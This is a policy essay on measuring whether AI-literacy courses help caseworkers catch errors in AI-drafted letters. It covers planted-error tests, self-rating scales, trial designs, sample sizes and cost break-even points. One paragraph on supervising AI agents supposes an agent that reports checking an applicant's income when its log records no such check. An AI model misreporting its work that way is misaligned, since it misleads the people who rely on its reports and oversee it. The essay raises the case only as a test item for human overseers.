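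An experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, shows why evaluations should count both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. They asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars, with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice.

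Participants in that experiment answered each question alone before they saw the advice, and part of the office's test could do the same. A caseworker who states the right income limit and then approves a letter with the wrong one has deferred to the AI. If she didn't know the limit, she needs training in benefit rules. The rest of the test should show her the AI's draft from the start, as happens at work.

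Staff should take the test four times:

| Test | What the office learns |
|---|---|
| Before the course | Whether trained and untrained staff started out equal |
| Just after | Whether the course taught the skill at all |
| Six months later | How much of the skill survives ordinary work and, probably, an update of the system |
| Twelve months later | Whether staff need the course every year |

Each round needs new letters, and some sets will be harder than others, as they were for the intelligence analysts. The office can account for this by giving different sets to random halves of the staff in each round. Later rounds should also use mistakes from the version of the system in use at the time. Otherwise a good score may only show that people remember errors the system no longer makes.

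The test should also cover many kinds of letter. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), research on practical exams has found that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. The paper also recommends capping a person's grade for a serious failure instead of deducting a few marks. A caseworker who approved a letter that wrongly stopped a family's entire income would then fail, even if she had caught a dozen wrong dates.

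### Why not just ask people?

A questionnaire would be much cheaper, and most measures of AI literacy are questionnaires. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, 13 of which ask people to rate themselves. But people may not know how they behave, and over-reliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

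The scales are also poorly suited to judging courses. Nobody had tested any of the 16 for measurement error, which is how much a person's score varies when her literacy hasn't changed. An employer therefore can't tell whether an employee whose score rises from 3.4 to 3.7 has learned something. Only a few scales had been tested for responsiveness, the ability to detect change over time.

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 288 Taiwanese teachers' self-ratings with their scores on 25 multiple-choice questions covering the same four areas. The teachers rated statements such as "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology". The correlations between ratings and scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for less than 6 per cent of the differences in scores. Some groups of teachers overrated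 themselves and others underrated themselves, so an employer can't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three other studies and found a correlation of 0.055, with a margin of error that includes zero. The exact figure is not very reliable, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest has an inconsistency in its reported statistics. But no study in the review reported a strong link.

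These comparisons are limited because the tests measured knowledge of AI, not the ability to catch errors. The evaluation of the French workshop for school pupils comes closer to measuring that ability. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how good their final answers were. The workshop pupils behaved differently from the comparison group, but their self-ratings barely moved, so an evaluator relying only on self-ratings would have concluded that the workshop did nothing.

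Questions about particular habits may work better than questions about general ability. Verí describes a 13-item scale, developed in six studies with 1,341 people, that asks whether people verify AI output. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. The scale is therefore useful for surveying untrained staff, but much less useful after a course that has just told everyone to verify, because they will know which answer the organiser wants.

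### Tests that people can fail

Tests with right and wrong answers have become more common since Lintner's review. Verí lists several:

| Test | What people do | Who took it during development |
|---|---|---|
| GLAT | Answer 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI | 355 students in higher education |
| AICOS | Answer 51 questions on understanding, applying and detecting AI, among other topics | 514 German-speaking adults |
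| AICOS-S | Answer a 12-question short form of AICOS | 2,131 German-speaking adults |
| Test by Klein-Avraham and co-authors | Answer 26 questions, some on how to interpret what AI produces | 800 Israeli adults |

These tests are good measures of knowledge, the second step from course to outcome. GLAT scores were better than students' self-ratings at predicting how well they did on tasks with a chatbot. AICOS-S takes a few minutes, and an employer can compare its staff with the typical German-speaking adult, who gets 8 of the 12 questions right.

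None of them would show whether a caseworker notices a wrong income limit. In a US Navy robotics programme that Verí describes, a scenario modelled on the job revealed more about trainees' practical AI literacy than general tests did. This is one study in an unusual workplace, but it supports basing tests on people's own tasks.

A test of this kind has to deal with people who use AI to take it. A caseworker could paste each letter into another chatbot and ask it to find the mistake. If the office allows that at work, the test should allow it too, but the score then partly measures the chatbot. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the AI alone the "AI floor", and model the chance of success as

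P = c + (1 − c) × F

where c is the floor and F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task. Suppose the chatbot alone finds 60 per cent of the planted errors and a caseworker using it finds 70 per cent. Then F is only 25 per cent, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. The floor also reduces what each letter reveals about her by a factor of 1 − c/P, here one seventh, so the test would need about seven times as many letters to be equally precise. The practical answer is to run the chatbot on the test beforehand, drop the errors it finds easily, and repeat this whenever the chatbot changes. Peh and colleagues have developed a commercial-style standard of their own, so they have an interest in the approach, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

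Letters are also simpler than the work that offices may soon hand to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Someone who supervises an agent has to limit what it can access, notice when new information has made its plan wrong, and check that it did what it reports. Verí found no validated test of an individual's ability to do all this. An office could still plant errors in an agent's work, such as a report that the agent checked an applicant's income when its log records no such check.

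### Planting errors in live work

People look harder when they know they are being tested. Airports avoid this problem by inserting weapon images into X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts, a method called threat image projection.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate on projected threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected weapons.

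They would not necessarily catch 88 per cent of real ones, because some of the projections look fake and a screener may learn to look for those instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags.

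A benefits office could avoid most of this by having the AI system write the planted error. If the office gives the system last year's income limit and asks for a letter, the result will read like any other letter. The software then has to stop that letter from being sent, even if the caseworker approves it.

As in the test, the office should also count the correct letters each caseworker holds back, which it can do from its ordinary files.

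Planting errors probably changes how people work, so in a trial of a course, both the trained and untrained caseworkers need to receive them. If only the trained group does, the course will appear to have caused any improvement that came from the reminders and feedback. If both groups do, the trial measures what the course adds to planted errors, which may be very little. That would be useful to know because planted errors are likely to be cheaper than the course.

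### Whom to compare

An evaluation also needs a comparison group that is free of selection bias. An organisation can create one in several ways, each suited to a somewhat different question.

| Design | How it works | Whose gain it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for places | More people apply than the course can take, and chance decides who gets in | People who wanted the course | It reveals little about people who would attend only if they had to |
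| Random order of roll-out | Every team takes the course, but chance decides when | All staff, including the reluctant | The comparison ends once the last team has trained |
| Random invitations | A course is open to everyone, and a random sample gets a personal invitation | People who attend because of the invitation | It needs a very large number of people |

A lottery suits a popular subsidised course that has to turn applicants away anyway. Under Article 4, the employer wants to train everyone eventually, so the natural design is to randomise the order in which teams take the course. Waiting teams can take a basic briefing so that the employer doesn't neglect its duty. The trial then measures what the longer course adds to the briefing.

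Measuring the twelve-month effect requires some teams to wait a year for training. The analysis also has to compare newly trained teams with teams that haven't trained yet. Suppose one team trains in January and gains 13 points, then loses 6 of them by July, when a second team trains and also gains 13. An evaluator who uses the first team as the comparison for the second will subtract −6 from +13 and report a gain of 19 points instead of 13.

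Evaluators can randomly choose whom to invite to free online courses, even though these courses cannot turn anybody away. But most people ignore an invitation. If invitations raise attendance by 10 percentage points, roughly what the Swiss vouchers achieved, a course that adds 10 points to the scores of those who take it will raise the invited group's average by only 1 point. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people.

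### Getting used to the AI

All these designs compare people who took a course with people who didn't. Using AI also changes people, and the effect depends on how long they have used it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this effect.

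They define several effects that a trial can estimate. The invented figures below show how these effects differ, using the share of letters that a benefits office sends out without mistakes.

| Caseworkers' history with the AI | Correct letters |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 90% |
| Get it today for the first time | 96% |
| Have had it for a year | 93% |
| Had it for a year, but must work without it today | 86% |

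The immediate effect is 6 points (96 − 90). The habituation effect, from growing used to the system, is −3 points (93 − 96). Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 3 points after a year with the AI. The skilling effect is −4 points (86 − 90), because these caseworkers have become worse at the job without AI. An office that ran its trial in the first week would report twice the gain that remains after a year and miss the loss of skill.

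To estimate all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people always have the AI, some never do, some start at random dates, and others stop at random dates. A lottery can also decide who takes the course. Few offices will do all of this, but even a small group that starts later and an occasional day without AI would help.

Habituation also affects the best time to test a course. Suppose untrained caseworkers catch 70 per cent of errors in their first week with a new system and 50 per cent after a year, while trained ones catch 72 and then 62 per cent. The benefit of the course grows from 2 percentage points to 12 because it mainly slowed the growth of complacency. If caseworkers forgot what they had learned, the benefit would shrink over time instead. Evaluators should therefore record both how long ago each person trained and how long they have used the system.

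Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. Chatbots and other generative systems often change, so an evaluator should also record which version each person used and treat a major update as a new starting point.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose untrained staff catch 50 per cent of planted errors and a course would raise this to 60 per cent. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

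n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With one planted error per person, the answer is about 385 people per group.

More errors per person reduce that number, but not in proportion, because a second letter from the same caseworker reveals less than a letter from someone new. If the results of one person on any two letters have a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumption, the numbers are as follows:

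| Planted errors per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 385 |
| 5 | 139 |
| 10 | 108 |
| 20 | 93 |

There is little reason to go beyond ten. The test before the course helps more. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed per group falls from 108 people to 69. But some staff will leave or skip the last test, and members of a team tend to resemble each other. With 30 per cent lost by the end of the year and a small correlation of 0.05 within teams of ten, an employer that randomises teams needs about 143 people per group, or around 30 teams altogether.

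Checking for side effects can take more people. Suppose each person also judges 40 correct letters, of which untrained staff hold back 10 per cent. Detecting a rise to 18 per cent takes about 65 people per group, while detecting a rise to 13 per cent takes about 390. A trial of ordinary size can therefore rule out a large increase in correct letters held back, but not a small one.

A firm of fifty people can't run such a trial on its own. It could join other firms through a trade association if they all use the same AI system for similar work, or it could rely on results from larger employers and test only whether its own staff reach an acceptable level.

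### When a course pays for itself

The figures in this calculation are invented. A 20-hour course costs an employer €800 in wages per person. Each person handles 1,000 AI outputs a year, of which 20, or 2 per cent, are wrong. The course raises the share of errors each person catches from 50 to 60 per cent, so each catches 12 errors a year instead of 10.

Those two extra errors have to be worth €800 together, so the course pays if an average missed error costs more than €400. If the skill lasts only six months, she catches one extra error, and the error has to cost more than €800. In general:

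break-even cost of an error = cost of the course ÷ (outputs a year × share wrong × gain in detection × years the skill lasts)

| Share of outputs wrong | Extra errors caught in a year | Break-even cost if the skill lasts a year | Break-even cost if it lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | €80 | €160 |
| 2% | 2 | €400 | €800 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | €4,000 | €8,000 |

The wrong benefit letters in earlier examples cost the claimant and the office €110 each. A course like this would pay for itself if the AI got one letter in ten wrong and the skill lasted a year, but not if it got one in fifty wrong. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, long courses are worthwhile for fewer people, unless the remaining mistakes are expensive. A missed error in a diagnosis or a structural calculation can easily cost more than €4,000.

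Unnecessary rejections raise the break-even cost of an error, as they did for the online lesson. If each person rejects another 1% of their 980 correct outputs, and each rejection wastes €30 of work, the break-even cost rises from €400 to €547.

Measurement also costs money. A test of 50 letters at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, so four rounds take almost seven hours and cost about €267 per person in wages, a third of the price of the course. That is reasonable for a trial of a few hundred people whose results thousands of others can use, but excessive to repeat permanently for everyone.

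### What happens when the measure becomes a target

American job training has long had this problem. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the federal government rewarded local training centres according to how many trainees had jobs soon after leaving and how much they earned. A centre could collect these rewards by enrolling people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming.

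The economists James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith studied the system in 2002 and found that centres did respond to the standards. They judged the damage from cream-skimming to be small. More troublingly, they found that the short-run measures the government used to reward centres were only weakly related to the long-run effects of training, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

Workforce Pell, a new federal grant for low-income students on short job-training courses, has similar rules. According to the New Mexico Higher Education Department, courses must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and take 150 to 599 hours. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that at least 70 per cent of students must finish and at least 70 per cent of graduates must have a job in the second quarter after finishing. Tuition and fees may not exceed the course's "value-added earnings", the median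 earnings of its graduates minus 150 per cent of the federal poverty line for a single person. The amount subtracted was $22,590 in 2024.

Despite the name, this figure doesn't show what the course added, because the calculation ignores what students earned before and has no comparison group. Two invented courses, leaving aside the adjustment for regional prices, show what can go wrong:

| | Median earnings before | Median earnings after | Actual gain | "Value-added earnings" |
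|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course for people with steady jobs | $32,000 | $32,000 | $0 | $9,410 |
| Course for people with little work | $10,000 | $24,000 | $14,000 | $1,410 |

The first course may charge up to $9,410 even though it teaches nothing. The second may charge only $1,410, although its students gained far more. Even that gain could include some recovery that would have happened anyway. A college that wants to stay in the programme has a reason to recruit students like those in the first course.

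The Presidents Forum (2026) notes that graduates who go on to further study are left out of the earnings calculation but still count in the placement rate. A college's results may therefore suffer if its best students continue full-time without a job. According to Whiteboard Advisors, state governors calculate the completion and placement rates. They may be reluctant to find that courses in their own state have failed.

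Still, these tests measure what happens after a course ends, and officials can apply them cheaply with existing records. Neither the British goal of training 10 million people nor Article 4 includes such a measure.

A provider that earned a bonus for its trainees' catch rate could game it by planting easy errors, training people on the test letters, teaching them to reject everything, or persuading weak performers to drop out. Somebody other than the provider should choose the errors and keep them secret. The score should also count correct output that trainees reject, and it should cover everyone who started the course. Above all, any bonus should depend on the difference in scores between people who won a place by lottery and people who lost. A provider would then gain nothing from recruiting strong applicants, because the comparison group would be just as strong.

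Even then, it would be safer to use the results to choose between courses than to base providers' pay on them. The stronger the incentive, the more effort people will put into finding an unforeseen way to game the results.

### Who could do this

The European Artificial Intelligence Board has the clearest opportunity to influence how programmes are measured, because Article 4(3) requires it to set common objectives. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union presents these as objectives for the Commission and the member states. The Board could recommend that publicly funded courses for people who approve AI output should increase the share of planted errors those people catch, without making them reject more correct output. It could also recommend that public bodies allocate places by lottery when a course is oversubscribed.

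The Commission must publish practical examples, and one of them could be a ready-made test, with instructions for planting errors and a spreadsheet that calculates the results. Small firms would benefit most, since few could design their own. Council ministers could also ask for this. *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (Council of the EU, 2026) reports that they approved conclusions on 19 November stressing the need for people at every stage of life to engage critically and responsibly with AI.

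Suppliers of AI systems know more than anyone else about how their products fail. With each major update, they could give customers a set of typical errors to plant in test material. Suppliers have some reason to leave out embarrassing errors, so customers should add ones they have found themselves.

Governments that offer free online courses could run the largest trials. Britain would need about 11,000 people in each group, each tested on ten planted errors, to detect a 1-point rise in the invited group's average. That is a tiny fraction of its 10 million goal. Persuading people who ignored the invitation to take the test would be harder, and the government would probably have to pay them.

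Employers that will use high-risk systems have less time, because the first rules on competent oversight take effect in December 2027. To get six-month results before then, they have to finish training by the end of May 2027. It is already almost too late to get twelve-month results.
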